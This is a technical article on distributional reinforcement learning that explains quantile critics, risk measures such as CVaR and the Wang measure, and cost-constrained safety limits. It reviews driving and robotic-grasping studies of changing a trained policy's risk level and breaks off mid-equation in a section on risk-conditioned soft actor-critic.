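# Setting a Trained Policy's Attitude to Risk with Distributional Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Safety Constraints Still Hold

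## What are return distributions, risk measures and safety constraints?

Distributional reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns how likely each possible total reward is for each action it could take. Most reinforcement learning estimates only the average. The learned distributions let an operator change a trained agent's attitude to risk without retraining it. A single number, the risk level, sets how much the agent ranks actions by their bad results rather than their average result.

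Many such agents also have a safety constraint, such as a limit on collisions. If engineers have checked that limit at one risk level, the check may no longer apply at another, because the agent acts differently. Stating this problem exactly requires terms from reinforcement learning and from financial mathematics, where most of the theory of risk measures began.

### Returns and their distribution

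A reinforcement learning agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$, such as the positions of a robot and the obstacles around it. The agent takes an *action* $a$ and receives a number, the *reward* $R$. The environment then moves to a new state $S'$, usually with some randomness. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns to every state a probability for each action. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given point on:

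$$Z(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t,$$

where the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows its policy afterwards.

The return is a random quantity. Two runs from the same state with the same action can end very differently. Standard methods learn its mean, $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)]$, with the help of Bellman's equation, by which the mean return now equals the expected reward plus the discounted mean return from the next step:

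$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(S',A')].$$

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, took the expectations out and worked with the *return distribution*, the probability distribution of $Z(s,a)$ itself. It obeys the distributional Bellman equation,

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A').$$

The $D$ over the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution, though their values may differ in any single run. On the right, the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from them are all random. To build the distribution on the left, one multiplies the possible returns from each next step by $\gamma$, adds the reward, and mixes the resulting distributions in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the return from the next state is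 0 or 20 with equal probability. The total return is then 1 or 19 with equal probability, but a method that learns only the mean stores 10, a return that never occurs.

Bellemare and colleagues trace the equation to work on decision processes in the 1970s and 1980s, long before its use in deep learning. They also proved that, for a fixed policy, each application of the right-hand side shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, as measured by the Wasserstein metric, a distance between distributions. Repeating the step therefore leads to the true return distribution from any starting guess. If the agent also improves its policy along the way, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. The textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) sets out the full theory.

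### Learning a distribution by its quantiles

The *critic*, the learned model that predicts the return, has to represent a whole distribution with a limited set of numbers. In the categorical method that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) named C51, the critic has a fixed grid of possible returns and learns the probability of each. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a fixed-quantile method, in which the critic has a fixed number of equally probable returns and learns their values.

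Those learned locations are estimates of quantiles. The quantile at fraction $\tau$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls. Written with the cumulative distribution function $F_Z(z) = P(Z \le z)$, it is

$$F_Z^{-1}(\tau) = \inf\{z : F_Z(z) \ge \tau\}.$$

The median is the 0.5 quantile. With ten outcomes, the fixed-quantile critic estimates the quantiles at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

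Quantile regression, a technique that economists used long before machine learning took it up, learns a quantile from samples by means of a lopsided loss. For a sample $z$ and an estimate $\theta$ the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z \ge \theta,\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - z) & \text{if } z < \theta. \end{cases}$$

A sample above the estimate pulls it up with force $\tau$, and a sample below pulls it down with force $1-\tau$. Take $\tau = 0.1$. Samples from above pull with force 0.1 and samples from below with force 0.9, so the pulls balance when nine samples lie above the estimate for every one below it, which is exactly the position of the 10 percent quantile. In symbols, the slope of the expected loss with respect to $\theta$ is

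$$(1-\tau)\,P(Z<\theta) - \tau\,P(Z>\theta),$$

and for a continuous distribution this equals $F_Z(\theta) - \tau$. The slope is negative below the quantile, zero at it and positive above it. When the return takes only a few values, there may be no $\theta$ at which $F_Z(\theta)$ equals $\tau$. The minimiser then satisfies $P(Z<\theta) \le \tau \le P(Z\le\theta)$, a condition that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, state for the samples that a critic actually learns from.

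After each step, the learning algorithm adds the observed reward to each of the discounted quantiles that the critic currently predicts for the next state. It uses these sums, rather than finished returns, as the samples, and compares each one with each quantile the critic predicts for the present state. The critic thus learns partly from its own earlier estimates. Later methods keep this scheme but change what the critic can represent. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of these, implicit quantile networks, which can produce the quantile at any fraction.

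### Risk measures

To choose between two actions an agent needs a rule that turns each return distribution into a single number. Such a rule is a *risk measure*, and the plain average is the simplest one. Distributional agents mostly use *distortion risk measures*, which are weighted averages of quantiles:

$$\rho(Z) = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\,F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

with weights $w(\tau)$ that are never negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights everywhere give back the mean. A cautious measure puts more weight on low quantiles, where the bad returns are, and a bold one puts more weight on high quantiles.

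*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Its weight is $1/\alpha$ on every quantile up to $\alpha$ and zero on the rest, so that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the mean, and lower values are more cautious. CVaR has no bold setting.

The *Wang measure* comes from insurance pricing. Its weight is

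$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\big(\eta\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A negative $\eta$ gives caution, zero gives the mean, and a positive $\eta$ gives boldness. The *power measure* has the same sign convention and the weights

$$w(\tau) = \begin{cases} (1+|\eta|)\,(1-\tau)^{|\eta|} & \text{if } \eta < 0,\\ (1+\eta)\,\tau^{\eta} & \text{if } \eta \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

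Papers on reinforcement learning often write these measures differently. In 2018, for instance, Dabney and colleagues gave the Wang measure as $\beta(\tau) = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\eta)$, which maps each fraction $\tau$ to a new one before the critic computes the quantile. The weights above are the slope of the inverse of this function, so the two forms give the same number. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), CVaR is common and easy to interpret but depends only on the worst part of the distribution, whereas the Wang measure depends on all of it.

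A small example shows what the risk level does. A delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Route B always returns 5. The mean of A is 7, so an agent that goes by averages takes A. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips on route A contains all the bad trips, with probability 0.1, and good trips for the remaining $\alpha - 0.1$. Hence

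$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = \frac{0.1\times(-20) + (\alpha-0.1)\times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

| Risk level α | CVaR of route A | CVaR of route B | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | A |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | either |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 0.25 | −2 | 5 | B |
| 0.1 | −20 | 5 | B |

The preferred route changes abruptly at $\alpha = 0.6$. The routes and the learned distributions stay the same, and only the number the agent uses to compare them changes. Moving $\alpha$ within the range from 1 to 0.6, or within the range below 0.6, has no effect on behaviour.

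The same two routes give different switching points under the other measures. Every distortion risk measure in effect replaces the bad outcome's probability of 0.1 with another probability $p$, which makes route A worth $10 - 30p$. Route B becomes preferable once $p$ exceeds one sixth, which happens at an $\eta$ of about −0.31 under the Wang measure and about −0.73 under the power measure. A risk level therefore has meaning only for a given risk measure, so an operator who changes the measure has to choose a new level.

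*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. This agrees with the integral above for continuous distributions, but it can be wrong when a single outcome has positive probability, as on route A. At $\alpha = 0.5$, route A's quantile is 10, so the formula includes every outcome and gives the plain mean of 7 instead of 4. It also jumps from −20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 7 at $\alpha = 0.11$, where the true value is about −17. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, worked out the correction, which counts only as much of the probability at the quantile as is needed to fill the fraction $\alpha$. "Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR, which they write with the opposite sign, as a loss. They showed that the corrected quantity changes continuously with $\alpha$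 for every distribution, which is useful when someone will be adjusting $\alpha$.

Some papers define $\alpha$ the other way round, so that a high value means caution. For example, 0.95 in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) corresponds to 0.05 here. All the formulas above apply a risk measure once, to the return of a whole episode (static risk). Many algorithms instead apply it again at every step (nested risk), which generally gives a different number.

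### Coherence

Researchers in finance call a risk measure *coherent* if it meets four conditions that a sensible measure should satisfy. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains these conditions by imagining a regulator that requires a deposit before a robot may operate. The deposit equals the risk measure applied to the robot's random costs, so a higher value is worse here.

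- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by 100.
- Positive homogeneity: if all costs double, the deposit doubles.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

Some familiar measures break these rules, including the mean cost plus the variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is better because its cost is lower in one situation and the same in the others. But its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this quantity picks the worse controller.

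*Value at risk*, a quantile of the cost, is not subadditive. Suppose two robots fail independently, each with probability 0.04, and each failure costs 100. Each robot's value at risk at the 95 percent level is zero, because it fails less than 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 7.84 percent, so the pair's value at risk is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate values. CVaR for the worst 5 percent is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

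A distortion risk measure is coherent if and only if its weights never fall as the outcomes get worse, a condition that *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) states in terms of losses. CVaR is coherent at every $\alpha$. The Wang and power measures are coherent when $\eta$ is zero or negative, but not when it is positive, which is the risk-seeking half of their range. Majumdar and Pavone reserve the name "distortion risk metric" for coherent measures, while *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it for the wider family, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

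Any coherent risk measure equals the worst average return over some fixed set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the probability of the bad outcome on route A can rise from 0.1 to one sixth, which lowers the average to 5. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore prepares the agent for bad outcomes up to twice as frequent as the critic predicts.

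### Limits on cost

A risk measure of the return tells the agent how to trade good outcomes against bad ones. A *safety constraint* rules some policies out, however well they pay. It needs a second signal, the *cost*, which counts unsafe events separately from the reward. Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode. The constrained decision problem, in the literature a constrained Markov decision process, is to find the policy that solves

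$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[Z] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(C) \le d,$$

where $\rho$ is the quantity under control and $d$ is the *cost limit*. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem in this general form, since a critic that learns the distribution of the cost can supply many different choices of $\rho$. Three matter most:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d, \qquad P(C > b) \le \delta.$$

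A limit on the average cost is among the most popular safety constraints, according to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). One reason is that an average cost has the same mathematical structure as an average return, so existing algorithms need little change. A limit on CVaR controls the average cost over the worst episodes, which are those with the highest total costs. A limit on the probability of exceeding a bound $b$, often called a "chance constraint", allows at most a share $\delta$ of episodes to exceed $b$.

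The robot on route A can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10 and all other trips cost nothing. The average cost is then 1, the CVaR over the worst quarter of trips is 4, and the probability of a cost above 5 is 0.1. If the cost limit is 2, the robot's average cost is within the limit but its CVaR is not. If the collision becomes a hundred times as severe, the average and the CVaR rise a hundredfold, while the probability of a cost above 5 stays at 0.1. Majumdar and Pavone conclude that chance constraints suit events that either happen or do not, and are unsuitable where the size of the damage varies. A 2026 paper on robot navigation, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, limits the CVaR of episode cost because the average can be acceptable when the tail is not.

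Some of these limits imply others. If the average cost over the worst 5 percent of episodes is at most $b$, then at most 5 percent of episodes can cost more than $b$, but the reverse does not follow. A limit on average cost can also enforce a limit on probability if every step outside a safe region has a cost of 1 and later steps count in full. The chance of ever leaving the region is then at most the expected number of steps outside it. But this bound can be loose. A policy that leaves with probability 0.01 and then stays outside for 100 steps has an average cost of 1, the same as a policy that spends one step outside in every episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost function can make an average constraint imply a probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. They coincide when an episode ends at the first unsafe event.

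Whether a constraint holds also depends on whether costs are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as one at the start, which makes little sense for safety. Chow and colleagues therefore leave the discount out of their chance constraint, and the navigation paper limits the undiscounted cost of the episode even though its critic learns the discounted cost.

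The CVaR also depends on which episodes the tail is taken from. Zhang and Weng compute it separately for each starting state and then average the results. If half of all starts lead to a cost of 0 and half to a cost of 10, that average is 5, but the worst half of all episodes has an average cost of 10. A policy can therefore meet a safety limit under one calculation and exceed it under the other.

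The $\alpha$ in a CVaR limit on cost is also different from the risk level that an operator sets for the return, because it is part of the constraint's definition. Changing the risk level changes the agent's behaviour but not the constraint, so we don't know whether the new behaviour still satisfies the constraint until we check.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Designers often handle collisions by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is a fixed coefficient. This penalty is not a safety constraint because the formula sets no limit on cost.

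The two routes show the difference. Suppose the return of −20 on route A comes from a collision penalty that the designer can vary. If a collision gives a return of $-p$, the mean return of A is $9 - 0.1p$, which exceeds route B's 5 when $p$ is below 40. An agent that maximizes the mean therefore always takes A at $p = 39$, colliding on 10 percent of trips, and always takes B at $p = 41$, never colliding. A collision limit of 5 percent can be met by taking A on a random half of the trips, for an average return of 6 with the original figures. No penalty makes this mix the only best choice. No risk level does either, because the collision rate jumps between 10 percent and zero at $\alpha = 0.6$.

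Experiments show similar jumps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated walking robot earned reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, and kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. By contrast, *MC-CPO* (2026), which studies tutoring software that might pursue a student's engagement at the expense of learning, reports that results in its larger experiments were not sensitive to the choice of coefficient between 0.05 and 5.

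*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, attributes such problems to penalty coefficients having no meaning on their own. A coefficient sets an exchange rate between quantities in different units, and its relation to the resulting cost is often nonlinear. In the paper's worked example, a designer had to solve the training problem seven times to find a coefficient that closely met the desired limit.

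Many algorithms for constrained problems use a penalty internally but adjust its coefficient during training. Chow and colleagues raise the coefficient while the constrained cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below. The coefficient is only a means of meeting the limit, which is part of the problem itself.

### Randomness and ignorance

A return distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with the world, such as traffic, a slipping wheel or the policy's own random choices. It does not describe uncertainty in the critic's predictions due to limited data. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos stressed this distinction in 2017, and the 2018 paper on implicit quantile networks calls the two *intrinsic* and *parametric* uncertainty. If the robot has tried route A ten times, there is a 0.35 probability that none of those trips was bad. In that case, a critic that fits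 the data well will predict a return of 10 with certainty. Its CVaR is then 10 at every $\alpha$, and even the most cautious setting sends the robot down route A. This kind of caution multiplies the probabilities of bad outcomes that the critic already predicts, so an outcome with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero. The same applies to costs. If the tail of the predicted cost distribution contains no collisions, the route may be safe, or the training data may have contained too few trips to show otherwise.

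## How can one learned distribution produce both cautious and bold actions?

The simplest way to change a trained agent's attitude to risk is to replace the risk measure it uses to score actions, without changing the critic. The agent then takes the action that scores highest under the new measure.

With a fixed-quantile critic, a robot can act cautiously or boldly on the same predicted returns by changing which of them it averages. Suppose the delivery robot's critic predicts ten equally probable returns for each route. For route A they are −20 once and 10 nine times, and for route B they are all 5. Averaging all ten gives the scores already worked out for $\alpha = 1$, so the robot takes A. Averaging only the lowest five gives the scores for $\alpha = 0.5$, so it takes B. A bold rule that averages the highest five gives 10 for A and 5 for B, which favours A more strongly than the mean does.

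The rule can also blend the mean with a measure of the tail. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, scored each action by

$$U = w\,\mathbb{E}[Z] + (1-w)\,\mathcal{R}(Z),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a tail measure such as the CVaR of the worst few percent of returns, and $w$ runs from 0 (fully cautious) to 1 (the plain mean). If $\mathcal{R}$ is the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, route A scores $27w - 20$, and the robot switches to route B once $w$ falls below about 0.93. The rule works with any distributional critic, though Théate and Ernst applied it during training as well as when acting.

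### Implicit quantile networks

A fixed set of quantiles is coarse in the tail. With ten of them, a CVaR at $\alpha = 0.03$ depends entirely on the lowest one. The implicit quantile network of Dabney and colleagues avoids a fixed set by taking the fraction $\tau$ as an input along with the state. For each action, it outputs an estimate of the $\tau$-quantile of the return, written $Z_\tau(s,a)$ below.

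The first layers convert the state, here the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers. A separate small layer takes 64 cosines, $\cos(\pi i \tau)$ for $i$ from 0 to 63, and converts them into a second list of the same length as the first. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the final layers turn the product into one quantile per action. The network uses cosines because a simple linear conversion of $\tau$ performed poorly in early experiments.

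In training, the algorithm takes a recorded step, consisting of state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and draws two sets of fractions uniformly between 0 and 1. For each pair of fractions $\tau_i$ and $\tau'_j$ it computes the error

$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a') - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the agent's current policy would choose in $s'$. It then adjusts the network to reduce the quantile regression loss on these errors, slightly smoothed near zero. Because the fractions are new each time, the network learns the whole quantile function. Dabney and colleagues found that eight fractions in each set gave most of the long-term benefit.

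To act, the agent follows four steps:

1. Draw $K$ fractions $\tilde\tau_1, \dots, \tilde\tau_K$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Pass each fraction through a distortion function $\beta$.
3. Compute the quantile at each distorted fraction for every action.
4. Average the $K$ quantiles of each action and take the action with the highest average.

In symbols, the average for action $a$ is

$$\frac{Z_{\beta(\tilde\tau_1)}(s,a) + \dots + Z_{\beta(\tilde\tau_K)}(s,a)}{K}.$$

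For the plain mean, $\beta$ leaves the fractions unchanged. For CVaR, $\beta(\tau) = \alpha\tau$, so at $\alpha = 0.25$ a draw of 0.8 becomes 0.2, and every draw falls in the worst quarter of the distribution. The Wang measure can shift draws down or up. A draw of 0.5 becomes about 0.23 with $\eta = -0.75$ and about 0.77 with $\eta = 0.75$. An operator who changes $\alpha$ or $\eta$ changes only the second step.

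Choosing an action takes the same amount of computation at every risk level. The layers that process the state run once, and the final layers run once per fraction. Dabney and colleagues used $K = 32$ fractions, so an agent with four actions computes 128 quantiles per decision. A fixed-quantile critic is simpler because one pass through the network produces all its quantiles, and the risk level changes only their weights.

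Random fractions make the score noisy. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the exact CVaR of route A is 4, and the robot should take route B. But each distorted fraction has a one-in-five chance of landing on the bad outcome, and with 32 draws the average exceeds 5 about 36 percent of the time. The robot would then take route A, even with a perfect critic. With 32 evenly spaced fractions, route A always scores about 4.4 and the robot always takes B. In an informal check on their games, Dabney and colleagues did not find the agent sensitive to the number of draws, $K$, but this number matters most when a decision is close, as it is here.

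### Early results on games and grasping

In the first experiments with this method, in 2018, Dabney and colleagues compared several risk measures on six Atari video games and judged every agent by its ordinary average score. Two cautious settings clearly outperformed acting on the mean in two games, *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more cautious setting, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, did somewhat worse than the mean in two others, *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. A bold Wang setting, $\eta = 1.5$, did significantly worse than the mean in three of the six games. A measure fitted to human choices, which gives less weight to both tails, performed almost the same as the mean.

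Oddly, an agent with a cautious objective earned a higher average than one that maximizes the average directly. Dabney and colleagues left the reason open, but suggested that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which in many games brings more points. If so, the gain depends more on how Atari games award points than on any general benefit of avoiding risk.

They also used the distorted score to choose $a'$ in the training targets, so each setting had its own agent, whose critic learned the returns of its own cautious or bold policy. The experiment compared risk measures but did not test what happens when an operator changes the setting of a trained agent.

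*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. The robot used a camera image to choose how to move or turn its gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. A successful grasp earned a reward of 1, a failed one earned 0, and each step subtracted 0.01. In simulation, the robots learned by practice. For the physical robots, the researchers trained the policies on 559,642 recorded episodes, then tested each on 210 grasps spread over seven robots.

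| Scoring rule | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, earlier method without distributions | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Mean, implicit quantile version | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| Wang, η = 0.75 (bold) | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| Wang, η = −0.75 (cautious) | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Power, η = −2 (cautious) | 95.0% | 83.8% |

Most of the real-world gain over the earlier method came from learning a distribution, which raised the success rate by 12 percentage points before any caution was added. The best cautious setting added another 5.6 points, or about 12 grasps out of 210. If the grasps were independent, that gain is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The 9.5-point gap between the bold and cautious Wang settings is about 2.6 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

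The robots' behaviour also differed visibly. With the cautious CVaR policy at $\alpha = 0.4$, a robot would drop a badly held object and try for a better grip. The bold policy pressed hard against the bin and the objects, and sometimes threw objects out. Four gripper fingers broke under the bold policy, eight under the three policies that used the mean, and one under the three cautious policies. Bodnar and colleagues note that these counts are too small for statistical significance. But the cautious robots often never tried to pick up a paper cup sleeve, which is difficult to grasp, because they kept looking for an ideal position.

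The grasping policies learned from the same recordings, but the paper reports no test that changed the risk level of one trained policy. It shows that different scoring rules lead to different behaviour, without showing that one critic can be used with all of them.

### Early driving studies

The clearest early test of changing a policy's attitude to risk only at deployment was a driving simulation. In *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (2021, first published in 2019), Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll simulated a car turning at a T-junction among drivers who might or might not brake for it. The car chose among four accelerations. It received a reward of −1,000 for a collision, 100 for reaching the goal and −5 for each step. The researchers trained a critic with 200 fixed quantiles, always choosing actions by the mean. They then switched the trained agent to CVaR at $\alpha = 0.7$, which they had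 picked in a coarse comparison on the training data.

Over 10,000 test runs in each of four scenarios, the average collision rate fell from 1.68 to 0.70 percent, while the average crossing time rose from 5.16 to 6.19 seconds. Nearly all the delay came from one scenario, a right turn into a platoon of cars, where the crossing time rose from 6.98 to 10.83 seconds and the collision rate fell from 1.15 percent to zero. In the other three scenarios, the cautious car took at most a tenth of a second longer.

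The Wang measure did about as well as CVaR in those three scenarios. In front of the platoon, however, the car never crossed within the 14 seconds allowed, a failure that could not have been predicted from the measure's average over the other scenarios. Bernhard and colleagues had set $\eta$ to a mild −0.2 and had already noticed that this measure was very sensitive to its parameter.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes a similar change in the driving simulator CARLA. Only during evaluation, the researchers scored a trained agent's actions by a low quantile instead of the mean. The agent improved on almost every safety measure. It did collide with other cars more often, but the impacts were about half as severe.

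In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) trained one implicit quantile network for junctions with blocked views. They drew a new $\alpha$ at random for each training episode, so that the critic's data came from the whole range of settings and they could choose any $\alpha$ at run time. The car's three actions were to increase, decrease or maintain its acceleration.

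A separate safety layer checked every action against worst-case assumptions and replaced unsafe ones with an emergency manoeuvre. No policy collided at any setting, so the results only compare speed and comfort. Comfort was measured by an interference score, which is higher when the safety layer intervenes more harshly. With perfect sensors and few cooperative drivers, the fastest setting crossed in 9.80 seconds and scored 25.03, while the most comfortable took 11.73 seconds and scored 10.00. An agent that did not learn distributions took 20.00 seconds and scored 10.79. Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ on the benchmark and reported the best for each purpose, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

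Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, instead trained a new agent for each risk level. In dense traffic, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 1.7 percent to 0.6 and then 0.2 percent, but increased the crossing time from 33 seconds to 37 and then 45. These results can't be compared fairly with those from changing the risk setting after training, because the junctions and rewards differ too much. Driving researchers still use learned return distributions, as in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026).

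### Continuous actions

The driving agents above with published action sets all had only a few actions, so scoring each one took little compute. Many robots instead choose actions from a continuous range. The wheeled robot in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Choi, Dance and colleagues, 2021) sets a forward speed and a turning speed about every 0.15 seconds. A grid with 100 values for each speed would have 10,000 actions, and scoring them at 32 fractions each would require 320,000 quantiles per decision. For an arm with seven joints, even ten values per joint would give ten million actions.

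For robotic grasping, Bodnar and colleagues searched for actions with the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidates, scores them, and draws the next round near the best ones. Two rounds of 64 candidates, with 32 quantile fractions each, require computing 4,096 quantiles per decision. The risk level remains adjustable because the search always uses the current scoring rule. But the search may miss the best action, and it has to run again at every step.

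Most work on continuous control uses a second network, the *actor*, which outputs an action directly. *DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines an actor with a quantile critic. During training, the critic scores the actor's proposed actions, and the algorithm adjusts the actor to raise the scores. Replacing the mean in this score with a risk measure can make the actor cautious. In DSAC, the critic's quantiles describe the return plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

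An actor is fast because it needs no search, but it rules out the adjustment described above. After training, the robot acts without using the critic, so changing the scoring rule has no effect on its actions. The designer must either train another actor or use a risk-conditioned policy, which takes the risk level as an input.

### What the new setting leaves unchanged

Where an agent does score its actions at deployment, a new risk level changes the scores but not the critic. The critic still predicts returns for the policy it was trained with, because the training error above contains $a'$, the next action under that policy. Each learned distribution therefore describes the return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its *training* policy from then on.

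Suppose a car's critic learned from a policy that maximized the mean return, and an operator now sets $\alpha = 0.2$. The car compares braking with accelerating by the mean of the worst fifth of each action's returns. But the critic predicts those returns as if the car will go back to maximizing the mean after this step, when it will actually apply the cautious rule at every step. The delivery robot does not have this problem only because it makes a single choice per trip.

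Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that decisions made this way may be inconsistent over time, but accepted this so they could adapt the risk measure to the traffic without retraining. Hoel and colleagues objected that the procedure uses the wrong return distribution for a cautious agent and "could lead to arbitrary decisions".

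## How is a policy trained to take the risk level as an input?

If an operator changes the risk measure of a trained agent, the agent's return distributions still describe the policy it learned under the old measure. A risk-conditioned policy avoids this by training on many risk levels. The algorithm draws a level at random and gives it to the policy as an input alongside the state. If the critic also receives the level, it can predict the returns of a policy that stays at that level. The method also works for robots with continuous actions, because the operator changes the actor's input rather than the critic's scoring rule.

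### DSAC learns one level at a time

The best-known method of this kind, *risk-conditioned distributional soft actor-critic* (RC-DSAC), extends DSAC, which Ma and colleagues released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2025. DSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that adds a bonus of $-\kappa \log \pi(a|s)$ to the reward, where $\kappa$ sets the bonus's weight. The bonus is large when the policy gave the chosen action a low probability, so it keeps the agent trying different actions.

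In the risk-sensitive version of the journal paper, the quantile critic learns two distributions, $Z_R$ for the rewards and $Z_H$ for future bonuses before weighting by $\kappa$. The actor then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(Z_R(s,a)) + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[Z_H(s,a)] - \kappa \log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

The risk measure $\rho$ applies only to the rewards, so the agent is not risk-averse about its exploration bonus. But $\rho$ stays fixed throughout training, and each new risk level requires a new training run.

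Ma and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal near a danger zone. Each step at the centre of the zone has a 10 percent chance of a large penalty, and the chance falls with distance from the centre. In one task the agent is a moving point, and in the other it is a four-legged "ant" that also has to learn to walk. For each risk measure, they trained five agents and tested each on 100 episodes. Returns closer to zero are better.

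| Risk measure in training | Point: mean return | Point: mean of worst 10% | Ant: mean return | Ant: mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.61 | −441.5 | −813.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427.1 | −775.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920.5 | −1,622.9 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | −7.12 | −11.28 | −383.5 | −650.8 |

On the easy task, training at $\alpha = 0.1$ gave the best result for the worst 10 percent of episodes, as intended. On the hard ant task, it gave the worst result by the same measure because the agent did not learn the task in the time allowed. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor exploration, since CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives no weight to the higher returns from which the agent could learn what to aim for. The cautious Wang setting, which gives some weight to every quantile, did best on the ant task in both columns. A low risk level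 can therefore be a poor setting for training, even when the operator wants a cautious agent.

### Adding the risk level

In RC-DSAC, Choi and colleagues gave the risk level to both networks. The actor becomes $\pi(a|s,\alpha)$, and the critic's estimate of the $\tau$-quantile becomes $Z_\tau(s,a;\alpha)$. For a recorded step with state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the critic's error is

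$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma\big[Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a';\alpha) - \kappa\log\pi(a'|s',\alpha)\big] - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a;\alpha),$$

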